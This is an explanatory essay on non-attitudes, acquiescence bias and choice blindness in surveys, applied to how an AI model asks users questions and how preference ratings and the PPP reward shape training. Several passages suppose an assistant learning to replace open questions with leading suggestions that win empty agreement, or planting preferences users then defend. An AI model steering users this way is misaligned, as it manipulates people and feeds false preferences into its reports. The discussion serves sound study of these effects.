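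The reply shows that many of these answers are sincere but address a different question. Suppose an assistant asks the hiking-boot buyer who has never heard of lug depth whether he wants deep lugs. He might say yes because "deep" sounds sturdy. He does want sturdy boots, and the assistant could use his answer if it knew what he meant. If it takes the answer literally, he may end up with boots that suit mud when he walks mostly on rock. Asking what he hopes the lugs will do would reveal the misunderstanding.

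Questions about invented subjects can't show how often people answer without an opinion on real ones, because real issues give people more information to draw on but also more chances to bluff. A study in Champaign-Urbana, Illinois, which Smith describes, came closer to measuring this by checking what people knew about real issues. Depending on the issue, 14% to 47% of those who couldn't define a term in the question gave an opinion anyway. Some of those opinions may have been reasonable. A person who opposes all government price controls doesn't need to know the current minimum wage to oppose raising it.

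Answers about invented subjects, like the mild answers in Pew's experiments, don't seem to be random. Someone who reads the same meaning into a question each time will probably give the same answer. For this reason, Smith expects answers about fictitious laws to be fairly consistent. Researchers using a retest would then class these answers as opinions, even though the laws don't exist.

### Converse's two kinds of people

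Most of the evidence for random answers comes from a panel of American voters whom the University of Michigan's Survey Research Center interviewed in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Philip Converse compared each person's answers to the same policy questions across the interviews. The correlations between interviews two years apart were only about 0.3 to 0.5, where 1 would mean everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else.

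Converse thought it unlikely that people had changed their minds. Overall support for each policy hardly moved, so nearly everyone who switched one way would have had to be offset by someone who switched the other way. Answers given four years apart were also typically as highly correlated as answers given two years apart. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the four-year correlations should have been lower.

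Converse proposed instead that the public consisted of two groups. One had real opinions that never changed, and the other had none and answered at random at every interview. Suppose that 20 out of 100 people have an opinion and the other 80 toss a coin between "agree" and "disagree" each time. At the second interview, about 40 of the coin-tossers switch sides. The remaining 60 people repeat their first answer, 20 because it is their opinion and about 40 by chance.

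If c is the share of people who switch sides, the share with a real opinion, s, is:

s = 1 − 2c

With 40% switching, s is 20%. The third interview tests this. Of the 60 people who gave the same answer twice, all 20 with an opinion and about half of the other 40 should give it again, or 67% in total. The 40 who switched are all coin-tossers, so only half should repeat their second answer, which means it should not help predict their third.

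The model's predictions were almost exactly right for one question, whether the government should "leave things like electric power and housing for private businessmen to handle". The fit was close on other questions, but some people also seemed to have really changed their minds. On the most extreme reading of the data, up to 80% of people had no real position on an issue.

Converse treated a "don't know" reply as an open admission of a non-attitude, meaning that the person has no real opinion on the issue. If he was right, an assistant that presses for an answer mostly adds random answers, except when a user has an opinion she was withholding. The earlier retest formula also divides people into those who answer at random and those who hold an opinion.

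Some people in the panel gave a no-opinion reply in 1956 but took sides in both later interviews, which is close to a converted answer. Smith compared them with people who had taken a side from the start. He used gamma, a measure of association that is 0 when two sets of answers are unrelated and 1 when they line up as closely as possible. On power and housing, gamma between the 1958 and 1960 answers was 0.15 for those who had first said "don't know" and 0.37 for the others. On school integration, the figures were 0.41 and 0.56.

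People who had once said "don't know" later gave weaker answers, but not random ones, and the difference was much smaller on a subject that the whole country was arguing about. But nobody had pressed them, and they had two years to form an opinion, whereas a traveller who answers an assistant ten seconds after saying "I don't know" has not had that time.

### Achen's objection

Christopher Achen reanalysed the same interviews and blamed the questions. "Measurement error is primarily a fault of the instruments not the respondents", he wrote in 1975. On this view, most people have stable opinions but answer vague questions differently from one interview to the next.

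The power and housing question, for example, is vague because it covers two subjects at once and the meaning of "handle" isn't clear. Smith imagines a voter who wants strictly regulated private electricity companies, and private housing with some public housing for the poor. Without changing her mind, she could strongly agree with the statement because she favours private ownership, then strongly disagree later the same day because it leaves out the safeguards.

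Three interviews make it possible to separate unreliable questions from changing opinions, given some assumptions. Let ρ be the reliability of the question, a the stability of people's opinions between the first and second interviews, and b their stability between the second and third. The three correlations between interviews are then:

r₁₂ = ρa

r₂₃ = ρb

r₁₃ = ρab

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives the reliability:

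ρ = r₁₂r₂₃ / r₁₃

If all three correlations are 0.4, then ρ is 0.4 and both a and b are 1, which would mean that everyone's opinion is perfectly stable and the question measures it badly. But the same correlations would appear if 40% of people had fixed opinions and 60% tossed coins, so they can't settle the argument between Achen and Converse. The method also assumes that errors are unrelated from one interview to the next. In Robert Erikson's analysis of this panel, 6 of 36 estimates of stability were above 1, the maximum possible value, which suggests that the assumptions don't quite hold.

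Converse's test on the people who switched sides can't establish whether their answers were random either. Suppose a voter leans towards private ownership but, because the question is vague, agrees with it only 80% of the time. The chance that she agrees and then disagrees is 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%, and the chance that she disagrees and then agrees is the same. Once she has switched, her second answer therefore doesn't indicate which way she leans, so it can't predict her third. A panel consisting only of voters who lean one way or the other would show the pattern that Converse took as a sign of random answers.

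Other evidence is mixed. If people who give inconsistent answers lack opinions, they should also be less educated and less interested in politics, but Achen and Erikson found no such relationship. However, education and political interest are very general measures. When Schuman and Presser asked people how important a particular issue was to them, those who considered it important gave more consistent answers.

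A comparison of two politicians supports Converse. In a later panel, people rated how warmly they felt towards various public figures. The correlation between ratings two years apart was 0.72 for Edward Kennedy and 0.45 for Henry Jackson, a less famous senator. The questions differed only in the name, so vague wording can't explain the gap. People probably had less of an opinion about Jackson.

Both explanations probably apply to an assistant's questions. If it asks whether the Lisbon traveller wants to be "central", she may think of the sights one week and the railway station the next. Her answers will then change although her preferences haven't, and developers who retest her will count her as having no preference when they should be rewriting the question. But if she has never looked at a map of the city, clearer wording alone won't help.

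### Considerations that come to mind

John Zaller and Stanley Feldman offered a third explanation, which doesn't require people to have either a fixed opinion or none. They argued that most people have many considerations about an issue, some of them conflicting, and that when asked for an opinion they answer from whichever ones come to mind. A traveller may like old buildings, dislike hills, enjoy quiet evenings and want to be near restaurants. If she has just climbed four flights of stairs, she will probably think of the hills.

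Suppose that 70% of her considerations favour the old quarter and that she answers from one of them, drawn at random. The chance that she gives the same answer twice is:

0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58

A few people with firm preferences can produce the same repeat rate as many people with mild ones. In the earlier example, users repeated 58% of Assistant 2's converted answers, and the formula put the share of users with a preference at only 20%. The repeat rate would also be 58% if every user leaned 70–30 toward one answer. If every user leaned 90–10, it would be 82%, the same as for Assistant 1's users.

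On this account, a converted answer reflects what the traveller cares about, but it is only a small sample. If she draws five considerations instead of one and goes with the majority, she chooses the old quarter 84% of the time and, when asked twice, gives the same answer 73% of the time. An assistant could therefore get a more representative answer by asking what she enjoys about a neighbourhood before asking her to choose one.

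But the assistant also affects which considerations come to mind. If it mentions the views but not the hills, she will think mostly of considerations on one side, and may do so again if retested with the same wording. Her answer would be worthless under Converse's theory and a poor measurement of a fixed preference under Achen's. Under Zaller and Feldman's, the assistant is partly responsible for the answer, which seems the most realistic description of a conversation about an unfamiliar city.

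### Repeated ratings of AI answers

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent answers in two public datasets of ratings used in AI training. Annotators, the people who give these ratings, have to choose a score even when they have no real preference. In PRISM, annotators rated replies they received while chatting with language models. In PluriHarms, annotators rated the harmfulness of requests from 0 to 100.

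The researchers used software to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had encountered, and called a pair inconsistent if the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

Neither percentage is a clean retest result. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical replies as well as matching prompts. In the other 71, the person scored two different replies and may have had good reason to rate them differently. The percentage also depends heavily on which pairs are included. In a check that used a much larger pool of similar PRISM pairs, about 55% were inconsistent.

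The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of requests. In four of them, the researchers judged one request to be more harmful, so a careful person should have rated the two differently. The other three pairs asked for essentially the same thing in different words. On those, a person's two ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 in 17%. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and another version of it at 0. Ratings differed by more than 30 points in 24% of cases for the reactor pair, compared with only 5% for a harmless pair of questions about Goldman Sachs executives.

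For a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed the inconsistent PRISM pairs to 44 in which the prompt, the reply and the model were the same. One person said "Hello", received "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and rated that reply 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West was a good role model.

The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases (57%) as non-attitudes, including the greeting, and 14 (32%) as constructed preferences, including the reply about West. They attributed most of the rest to confusion or careless reading. They had selected these cases because the ratings disagreed, so the 57% does not apply to annotators or ratings in general. The 25 cases are less than 4% of the 683 similar pairs, but the researchers did not classify the other 92 inconsistent pairs.

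The classification also depended on the researchers' judgment of whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about each exchange. They decided that nobody could about greetings and thanks, so all 18 inconsistent cases of that kind counted as non-attitudes almost by definition. An annotator might have given the greeting 100 one time because nothing was wrong with it and 10 another time because it was dull.

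Their most consequential finding is that leaving out the more inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. For this analysis, they measured inconsistency differently, as how much a person's ratings varied within a theme such as privacy relative to how much they varied overall. People with more variation also rated requests as less harmful, and the two halves of the group differed by an average of 13 points.

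Filtering might therefore have removed either noise or a more lenient point of view. An annotator who carefully separates mild privacy questions from serious ones will give more varied ratings within that theme than one who calls them all dangerous. The researchers also simulated verdicts from only five annotators at a time, so some close votes would probably have changed even if they had dropped annotators at random. They leave open whether filtering would improve a model trained on the ratings.

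### How much empty ratings matter in training

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how unreliable ratings affect a reward model, which learns from people's choices between two replies to score new ones. Wu reversed some of the choices in a large dataset before training. Reversing about 16% of them halved the average gap between a smaller model's scores for preferred and rejected replies; for a larger model, it took about 33%.

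A random choice between two replies is wrong only half the time, so roughly a third to two-thirds of the choices would have to be random to do the same damage. Training can therefore tolerate quite a lot of guessing. But the damage is hard to spot, because reversing 10% of the choices lowered the smaller model's accuracy by less than one percentage point.

Reversing the 30% of choices where the two replies were closest in quality nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the clearest winner left it largely intact. Converted answers probably resemble the close calls, since people are more likely to say "I don't know" when nothing stands out. If so, a small share of empty answers could do more harm than its size suggests.

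Developers can look for such answers by repeating some questions. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of an annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat, and estimate that this adds about 5% to the cost. Judging a single annotator takes at least 15 to 20 repeated items. A traveller planning four days in Lisbon won't answer 15 questions twice, so a developer couldn't use this method to tell whether she meant what she said about the old quarter. The developer could still use it to compare question wordings across many users.

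### Defending an answer that someone else chose

A person may repeat an answer exactly without having had an opinion when they first gave it. In 2005, the psychologist Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between photographs of two faces and then explain their choice. In some trials, the researchers secretly switched the photographs, so that people were shown the face they had rejected. Participants noticed only 13% of the switches at the time. In the other cases, they often gave detailed, confident reasons for a choice they hadn't made. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

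It is less common when people have stronger views. In later experiments that reversed people's answers about moral and political issues, participants noticed a third to a half of the changes, but many still argued for the opposite of what they had originally said.

Wu adapted the experiment to test how people rate AI replies. Fifty people each read 20 pairs of replies and chose the better one in each pair. Four times per person, the next page showed the rejected reply, labeled as their choice, and asked them to justify choosing it. People did not point out the switch in 91% of the 200 cases. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the rejected reply, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

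The 91% includes some people who noticed something. About 40% of participants showed some awareness of the switches, and some of the justifications described the original choice instead of the reply on the screen. A participant might also have thought that the website had made a mistake and not bothered to mention it. Many of the choices may have reflected weak preferences, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The experiment is more informative about people with mild preferences than about people with firm ones, but users who first say "I don't know" often have mild preferences.

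The reasons people give also don't show whether they had a preference. Wu describes an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position. They explained their choice by citing nonexistent differences between the pairs.

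False answers can also last. When Johansson's group let people choose between the faces again, the switched choices influenced what they picked. In another experiment, reversing people's answers to political questions changed how they intended to vote. Someone in these studies could give the same answer on a retest even though the opinion came from the experimenters. That doesn't mean stable answers are usually false, since nobody has tampered with the answers most people repeat.

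An assistant could cause the same thing by accident. Suppose it suggests the old quarter, the traveller says "sure", and it records that she prefers historic neighbourhoods. In their next conversation it mentions that she loves historic neighbourhoods, and she agrees, explaining that modern districts have no character. When she is asked again a month later, she states the same preference and gives reasons for it. If the assistant had first suggested the riverside, she might have given equally convincing reasons for liking to be near the water.

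## Experiments on the tendency to agree

An assistant that asks "Shall I go with the old quarter?" instead of "Which neighbourhood do you want?" will get fewer "I don't know" replies, but some people will say yes for reasons unrelated to the old quarter.

A yes is informative only if people who want something else would have said no. Suppose half of all users want the old quarter, and all of them say yes when the assistant suggests it. If 1 in 20 of the others also says yes, 95% of the yeses come from people who want it. If 12 in 20 of the others say yes, only 63% of them do, not much more than the 50% the assistant could have assumed without asking. A no is still informative, because nobody who wants the old quarter turns it down. Naming the old quarter unprompted is stronger evidence than a yes, because a merely agreeable user has no particular reason to pick it from a dozen areas.

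### A statement and its opposite

Researchers can detect a tendency to agree in a large group by giving a statement to a random half and its exact opposite to the other half. They can't tell from a single yes whether a person would have said yes to anything.

Schuman and Presser tested two opposite statements about the causes of crime. Kalton and Schuman report that 59.6% of people agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions. When the statement put more blame on social conditions, 43.2% disagreed, so 56.8% of those who took a side agreed. A researcher who used only one statement would have reported that most people blame individuals or that most blame society, depending on the statement.

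The two figures for agreement add up to 116.4%. Let b be the share of people who would agree with both statements if they heard both, and n the share who would reject both. Everyone else agrees with exactly one, so:

agreement with the first + agreement with the second − 100% = b − n

Here b − n is 16.4%. If the two halves of the sample were alike, at least 16.4% of people would have agreed with both statements. The share could be as high as 56.8%, if another 40.4% would have rejected both. Because each person heard only one statement, the experiment can't narrow this range or identify who would have agreed with both.

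Someone who thinks individuals and society are equally to blame can sensibly reject both statements. Each such person offsets someone who agrees with both, so b is probably higher than 16.4%. We also can't tell from the total why people agreed. Some may have been polite, while others may have heard "individuals are to blame", thought of a burglar, and missed the comparison with society.

If the habit of agreeing raises agreement with each statement by the same amount, averaging 59.6% and 43.2% cancels out its effect and leaves about 51% of people blaming individuals.

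Researchers who measure a trait with many statements often use a balanced scale, where agreement counts towards the trait for half the statements and against it for the other half. Someone who agrees with five statements in favour of quiet holidays and five in favour of nightlife gets a score in the middle. This keeps her from appearing to prefer quiet, but she now appears to have moderate tastes, and the researchers still don't know what she wants.

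*Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity* (2026) reports 160 tests in which acquiescence on unbalanced scales could severely distort the relationship between two attitudes and even reverse its direction. People who agree with everything score high on both scales, so opposed attitudes can seem to go together. A developer who studied travellers' tastes by asking them to confirm preferences with a yes or no might wrongly conclude that people who like quiet streets also like living above a bar.

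### Questions that name the options

Another way to avoid the problem is to replace the statement with a question that lists the possible answers. *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options* (Saris, Revilla and colleagues, 2010) compares the two approaches in the European Social Survey, which interviews people in their homes. In an experiment covering 14 countries, people said how often doctors discuss a treatment with the patient before deciding on it, choosing from answers between "never or almost never" and "always or almost always". About an hour later, one randomly chosen group said how much they agreed that doctors usually do this, and another said how much they agreed that doctors rarely do.

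Answering the same question in two forms let the researchers separate people's opinions from their habits with each form. Their model is:

Y = hT + e

T = vF + mM

Y is the answer, e is random error, and T is the part of Y that isn't random. F is the person's opinion, and M is the person's way of using that answer format, including any habit of agreeing. The other letters are weights. When the variables are standardized, h² is the share of variation in the answers that isn't random, and v² is the share of that non-random variation that comes from opinions. Their product is the question's quality, the share of all variation in the answers that comes from opinions.

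| Subject | Named options | Agree/disagree, "usually" | Agree/disagree, "rarely" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors treat patients as equals | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Doctors discuss a treatment before deciding | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Doctors keep the whole truth from patients | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.20 |

Naming the options roughly doubled the quality of the first two questions compared with the better agree/disagree version. It didn't help with the third, probably because patients don't know what their doctors leave out.

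Acquiescence may explain part of the advantage. On the first two questions, v² was 1 for named options, 0.62 to 0.68 for "usually" and about 0.4 for "rarely", so the format strongly influenced answers to the agree/disagree versions. But Saris and colleagues caution that other habits could produce the same result. Someone who thinks doctors discuss treatments about half the time should disagree with both "usually" and "rarely", and has to guess how strongly. People who make this guess differently will give different answers even if none of them is inclined to agree.

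A second experiment, on people's jobs in ten countries, supports this caution. Questions with four named options had an average quality of 0.80, compared with about 0.6 for statements that people rated from "not at all true" to "very true". Random error accounted for nearly all of the gap, and v² was close to 1 for both forms, so acquiescence can't have contributed much. In Belgium, the statements did far better than the named options.

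*Much ado about acquiescence* (Lelkes and Weiss, 2015), however, argues that there is little evidence that naming the options improves data. The case for naming them specifically to reduce acquiescence is weaker than the table suggests, though it may still be a good way to write questions.

### How large the effect is

Much of the recent evidence concerns rumours and political facts. In *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions* (2023, corrected in 2025), Hill and Roberts compared opposite versions of 53 questions in surveys in the United States and China. For 52 of them, more people seemed to hold a belief when they expressed it by agreeing than when they expressed it by disagreeing.

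Some of the gaps were large. The FBI director told Congress about new emails shortly before the 2016 election. 64% of people accepted a statement that he had, but only 22% rejected a statement that he had not. Some people who knew the story may have missed the word "not". On another question, 24% agreed that regular people sometimes need to be a little violent to make sure votes are counted correctly, while 12% disagreed with a statement that they don't need to be.

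The surveys also seemed to show that less educated people were more prone to agree, as many earlier researchers had found. But in one survey's data, 14 of the 2,055 people had an education level of −3105, the survey company's code for "none of the above". After Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein removed them, people with postgraduate degrees appeared most prone to agree. Hill and Roberts published a correction.

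Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026), in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, then repeated the experiment with 2,193 people from the same online platform and 3,036 from a better-run panel. The average gap between opposite versions was 14.7 percentage points in the original survey, 11.7 in the repeat on the same platform, and 4.9 on the better panel, where education made no difference. Cruz and colleagues conclude that the odd result about postgraduates came from people who didn't read the questions and claimed degrees they didn't have. Attention checks didn't fully remove it.

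More than half of the effect on the cheaper platform may therefore have come from the people it recruited. Someone planning her own holiday has more reason to read a question than someone paid to finish a survey, so the lower figure is probably the better estimate for users of an assistant. It would be a poor estimate for users who click through every message to reach the booking page.

Wessman (2023), in *Investigating acquiescence response bias in a few Swedish questions*, found almost no sign of acquiescence. He randomly assigned members of an online panel to different question formats, and 4,444 of them completed most of the survey. Some rated a proposal to shrink the public sector and, on another screen, a proposal to enlarge it. They also rated a pair of opposite proposals about spending on a multicultural society. Fewer than 1% gave the strongest approval to both proposals in a pair.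 Questions that named the options got more positive answers than the agree/disagree versions, the reverse of what acquiescence would produce.

This is weaker evidence against acquiescence than it seems. Wessman counted only the strongest approval, so someone who mildly agreed with both proposals wasn't counted. The members had volunteered for the panel, and they could remember their first answer when they saw the opposite proposal. The formats also differed in other ways. Four of the five answers on the agree/disagree scale expressed some agreement, and those questions appeared together in a grid, while each question with named options had its own screen.

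The effect also appears outside rumours and cheap online panels. In 1974, the General Social Survey replaced an agree/disagree statement about women in politics with a balanced choice between two views, which changed people's answers. Schuman and Scott report that the result generally held up in 1982. But the size of the effect varies so much with the subject and the sample that a developer couldn't subtract a single rate of empty agreement from an assistant's yeses.

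### Why people agree

Politeness is the most familiar explanation. Some people dislike friction and find it easier to agree, whatever the subject. Others take a statement as the view of the interviewer or researcher, who presumably knows more than they do, and defer to it. According to satisficing theory, agreement is a shortcut. People tend to test a statement by looking for reasons it might be true, and those who want to save effort stop before they reach the reasons against it. Saris and colleagues find some support for each explanation.

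A traveller who says yes to be polite when an assistant asks about the old quarter may have no view of it at all. But if she looks for reasons to agree, she may think of tiled houses and small restaurants, like the idea, and mean her yes. If the assistant had asked about the riverside instead, she would have thought of the water and meant that yes too. Her answer is then a constructed preference, and the assistant has influenced which preference she formed.

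According to *The Psychology of Acquiescence*, a 1966 review, psychologists first understood the habit as a tendency to agree with statements that people are "at a loss to answer", because they lack knowledge or aren't sure what the statement means. This fits Hill and Roberts's finding of larger gaps in China, where several questions were about American rumours that few people would have heard. It would also help explain why the habit has seemed less important in psychological tests, where people often describe themselves, than in surveys about public affairs.

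Laziness alone doesn't explain the tendency to agree very well. Hill and Roberts found similar gaps on factual questions when they paid people for correct answers, which should have made a shortcut less attractive. Payment can't help people who have no idea of the answer, however hard they think.

The evidence on deference is mixed. In interviews about a health survey, people without a degree agreed with far more of the interviewers' leading probes than graduates did, which could mean that they deferred to someone of higher status. Cruz and colleagues found that agreement wasn't linked to education or political knowledge on their better panel, but those people weren't interviewed face to face. An assistant falls somewhere between a web form and an interviewer. Like an interviewer, it converses, and a newcomer to Lisbon has good reason to think it has more information about the city than she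 does.

### Whether a no-opinion option reduces agreement

If people without an opinion agree because a question gives them no alternative, offering a "don't know" option should reduce that agreement. McClendon (1991), in *Acquiescence and Recency Response-Order Effects in Interview Surveys*, tested this by telephone with questions about lawyers, self-esteem and anomia (a feeling of being adrift in society). The experiment compared different question forms, with and without an explicit "don't know" option. McClendon found extensive acquiescence but "very little evidence" that the option would reduce it.

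This counts against the idea that removing the "don't know" option mainly pushes people into saying yes. On the question about the courts, about 22% of people floated, meaning they said "don't know" only when they had the option. If floaters like these agreed with whatever they heard, removing the option would raise b, the share who would agree with both a statement and its opposite, by 22 points. With 300 people hearing each version, the margin of error on that change would be about 11 points. An experiment of that size would probably detect a 22-point rise, but it could easily miss the rise if only a quarter of floaters behaved this way. The result is therefore better evidence against all floaters switching to agreement than against some of them doing so.

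In a more recent test, Cruz and colleagues randomly offered some people a "not sure" option. On the better panel, the gap between opposite versions was largest when people had that option. This may be because people who are unsure about a strange claim tend to call it false when they have to choose, whichever version they see. Those answers would offset some of the empty agreement, and a "not sure" option would remove them. The questions were about facts, so the result may not apply to preferences.

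People who agree too easily may not be the people who choose a no-opinion option. A traveller who says yes because she has thought of one good reason feels she has an opinion, so she has no reason to press a button marked "no preference". Someone who agrees to be polite may find pressing the button almost as awkward as saying no. Adding the button beside "Shall I go with the old quarter?" would help users who know they don't mind, but it probably wouldn't filter out most of the yeses that don't reflect a preference.

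McClendon's experiment also kept the same kind of question for the people who lost the no-opinion option. A reward might encourage an assistant to replace an open question, such as "Which neighbourhood do you want?", with a suggestion, such as "Shall I go with the old quarter?" On McClendon's evidence, the suggestion is likely to cause more empty agreement than the missing option does.

Asking "The old quarter or the riverside?" keeps users from simply saying yes, but McClendon warns that a forced choice may replace acquiescence with another bias. McClendon found that people also favoured the last choice they heard, often on the same questions that produced acquiescence. *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally*, an analysis of 548 experiments in Gallup's telephone surveys, found the same preference. It was most common when the question or the choices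 were hard to understand, and when people had already answered many questions. Kalton and Schuman report a slight preference for the first choice on a printed list. A voice assistant might therefore bias users towards the last choice and a screen towards the first, but either can randomise the order so that the bias doesn't always favour the same neighbourhood.

### Confirmations, preselected options and what most people choose

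Agreeing with two opposite survey statements is inconsistent, but saying yes to an assistant's confirmation questions about two alternatives may not be. A traveller can say yes to both "Shall I book the old quarter?" and "Shall I book the riverside?" because she may be happy with either, whereas nobody can consistently believe both that individuals are more to blame than society and that society is more to blame than individuals.

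Suppose 70% of users accept the old quarter and 60% of another random group accept the riverside. At least 30% would then accept either, but they could include both indifferent users and those who say yes to anything. To separate them, developers could ask a third group about somewhere with an obvious drawback and no lower price, such as a business park by the airport, without acting on the answer. If 10% accepted it, at least some of the 30% would be agreeing too readily. The test would still miss people who go along with a plausible suggestion but would refuse a business park.

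The share of yeses that are empty also depends on how many users want what the assistant suggests. If 10% of users agree to anything and 60% want the old quarter, 64% will accept it, and only about 6% of those yeses will come from people who don't want it. If the same 10% agree to anything but only 5% of users want a houseboat, 14.5% will accept one, and about two-thirds of those yeses will be empty. An assistant should therefore check a yes to an unusual suggestion more carefully than a yes to a popular one.

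Small changes of wording may not help much. Kalton and Schuman report that experiments generally found little difference in the answers when people were asked whether they favour something or whether they favour or oppose it. Naming a real alternative often changed the answers a lot, though partly because it raised new issues. By analogy, "Shall I book the old quarter or not?" would probably get about as many yeses as the plain confirmation, while "Shall I book the old quarter, or would you rather be by the river?" might get quite different answers.

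These experiments didn't test preselected options, so we can only infer how their results apply to them. If a booking form has "old quarter" already ticked, the user can accept it without doing anything. Politeness should matter less than in a conversation, because she isn't refusing anyone. Saving effort should matter more, and so should deference if she reads the tick as a recommendation. A user who doesn't care can leave the box ticked, so the assistant never receives an "I don't care" that would lower its reward. Recording the result as "no objection" instead of "prefers historic areas" would at least stop the assistant from basing later suggestions on a preference she may not have.

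Telling users what most people choose adds both information and pressure. Someone who knows nothing about Lisbon can sensibly follow other visitors. The closest evidence in the survey experiments is YouGov's question about the fictitious Public Affairs Act, where mentioning their own party moved Labour voters strongly towards repeal. A traveller might follow "most visitors" in the same way. If she says yes because she trusts the crowd, that is a good enough reason to book a hotel, but her answer is weak evidence of her own taste in neighbourhoods.

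Even the smaller estimates of acquiescence could matter for converted answers. In the earlier example, 20 of the 100 users had no preference. With an excess of 5 points, 5 of the 100 would agree to anything, and if all 5 were in that group, they would make up a quarter of it. With the 16 points in the crime experiment, 16 such people would make up four-fifths. The experiments don't establish that empty agreement is concentrated in this way, but McClendon's results make it plausible. They suggest that knowing little about the particular subject may be a more important cause than a general lack of sophistication, and users tell an assistant "I don't know" most often on subjects they know little about.

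## Training experiments with simulated users who know what they want

People often give answers they have little basis for when a question makes that easy, and an assistant could learn to ask such questions if it trained on users who did this. But developers usually train assistants on simulated users who report what is in a written brief and otherwise say they don't know. PPP, the system that subtracts reward for "I don't know" replies, shows what an assistant can learn from these simulated users.

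### How PPP sets up a conversation

Sun and colleagues started with requests detailed enough to complete without asking anything. A language model then rewrote each one to keep at most one key detail. Software requests shrank from an average of 194 words to 11, and research questions from 97 words to 18. The simulator has the original request, but the agent sees only the vague version.

For example, one vague question is which company employed an author who had worked in Nepal. The precise version adds that he was a biotechnologist there, that the question is about January 2012, and that he published an article with eight co-authors in 2021. If the agent asked what his job was, the simulator could take the answer from the brief, so the question would be low-effort. If the agent asked where he was born, the simulator's reply would be "I don't know", and the agent would lose 0.1. The agent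 would lose 0.5 if it asked the user to find the article and look up the authors' employers.

The simulated users also have preferences about how the agent asks questions. Sun and colleagues wrote 20 of these preferences and used 12 in training. For instance, one user dislikes all questions, while another wants at least three. Two of the preferences are closely related to no-opinion replies. One user answers only multiple-choice questions and says "I don't know" to any other kind, and another is an amateur who says "I don't know" to technical questions.

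To please these two users, the agent has to offer options or use plainer words. This is good practice for helping someone like the hiking-boot buyer, who can't answer a question about lug depth. But when the simulator answers a reworded question, its answer comes from the brief. None of PPP's simulated users picks an option just because the question seems to require it.

### The reward for two sessions

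The total reward is the task score plus the points for questions and for following the user's preferences. On the main software task, the agent has to find which functions in a program need changing. Its task score runs from 0 to 1 and falls if it misses functions or names wrong ones. Following the user's preference adds 0.05, and so does asking only easy questions.

Suppose an agent gets a task score of 0.8, asks two easy questions and follows the user's preference. Its reward is:

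0.8 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.90

In a second session, the agent does equally well on the task and asks the same two questions. It also asks one that gets an "I don't know" and one that would send the user to search the code. It loses the bonus for easy questions, and its reward is:

0.8 − 0.1 − 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.25

The training procedure clips these totals to between 0 and 1 before using them. If the second agent's task score had been 0.2, its total would have been −0.35, which clips to 0. It could then have asked five more unanswerable questions without lowering its clipped total.

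Clipping also changes how much each "I don't know" lowers the reward. The table gives the reward after clipping for an agent that follows the user's preference and asks at least one easy question.

| Task score | Only easy questions | One "I don't know" as well | Two "I don't know" replies as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.85 |

The first "I don't know" lowers the reward by 0.15 in the middle row, because the agent loses the bonus and also receives a penalty. After a perfect result, it lowers the reward by only 0.05, because clipping had already removed the bonuses.

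How strongly training discourages a question depends on how large these differences are relative to the spread of rewards across eight attempts at the same request. The procedure subtracts the average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation, which measures that spread. If all eight attempts succeed perfectly but half include one "I don't know", the rewards of 1.00 and 0.95 become +1 and −1. If four attempts had instead failed with a reward of 0, two had earned 1.00 and two had earned 0.95, the successful attempts' rewards would become about 1.05 and 0.95.

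The same "I don't know" therefore counts about 20 times as much when every attempt succeeds as when half of them fail. A smaller penalty might still have a strong effect, because a small difference can decide which attempts training favours when they are otherwise equal.

### What the penalty changed

Unanswerable questions rose and then fell during PPP's training, plausibly because the agent first learned that asking helps with vague requests and then learned which questions to drop. Sun and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested the agent on complete software repairs, where it went from asking 0.1 questions per session to 1.8.

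To find out what each part of the reward did, they trained other versions without that part. The table shows results on the software task, from 0 to 100. The effort score is the percentage of sessions that PPP rated as low-effort for the user.

| Version | Task score | Effort score | Following preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.6 | 43.7 | 69.1 |
| Full reward | 56.3 | 75.6 | 89.3 |
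| Without the effort reward | 53.4 | 37.8 | 94.2 |
| Task success only | 56.8 | 42.5 | 57.4 |

Compared with training on success alone, including the effort reward roughly doubled the share of sessions that were low-effort for simulated users and made little difference to the task score. The effect on effort was smaller for research questions, where the effort score was 47.7 with the full reward and 44.8 without the effort part.

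In preliminary runs, an agent with no penalty or bonus asked 4.65 questions per session, of which Sun and colleagues counted 2.39 as good. With the penalty alone, it asked 0.81, of which 0.72 were good. The penalty removed nearly all the bad questions, but also about 70% of the good ones. Adding the bonus raised the number of good questions to 1.02. Some of the lost questions may have been redundant, but a test with a simulated user who knows everything in the brief can't measure how much a newcomer would have gained from talking through the options.

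PPP's effort rating penalizes an agent for getting a vague request wrong without asking anything, but the paper doesn't list this among the penalties in the training reward. Clipping would have removed such a penalty anyway if the task score was 0.

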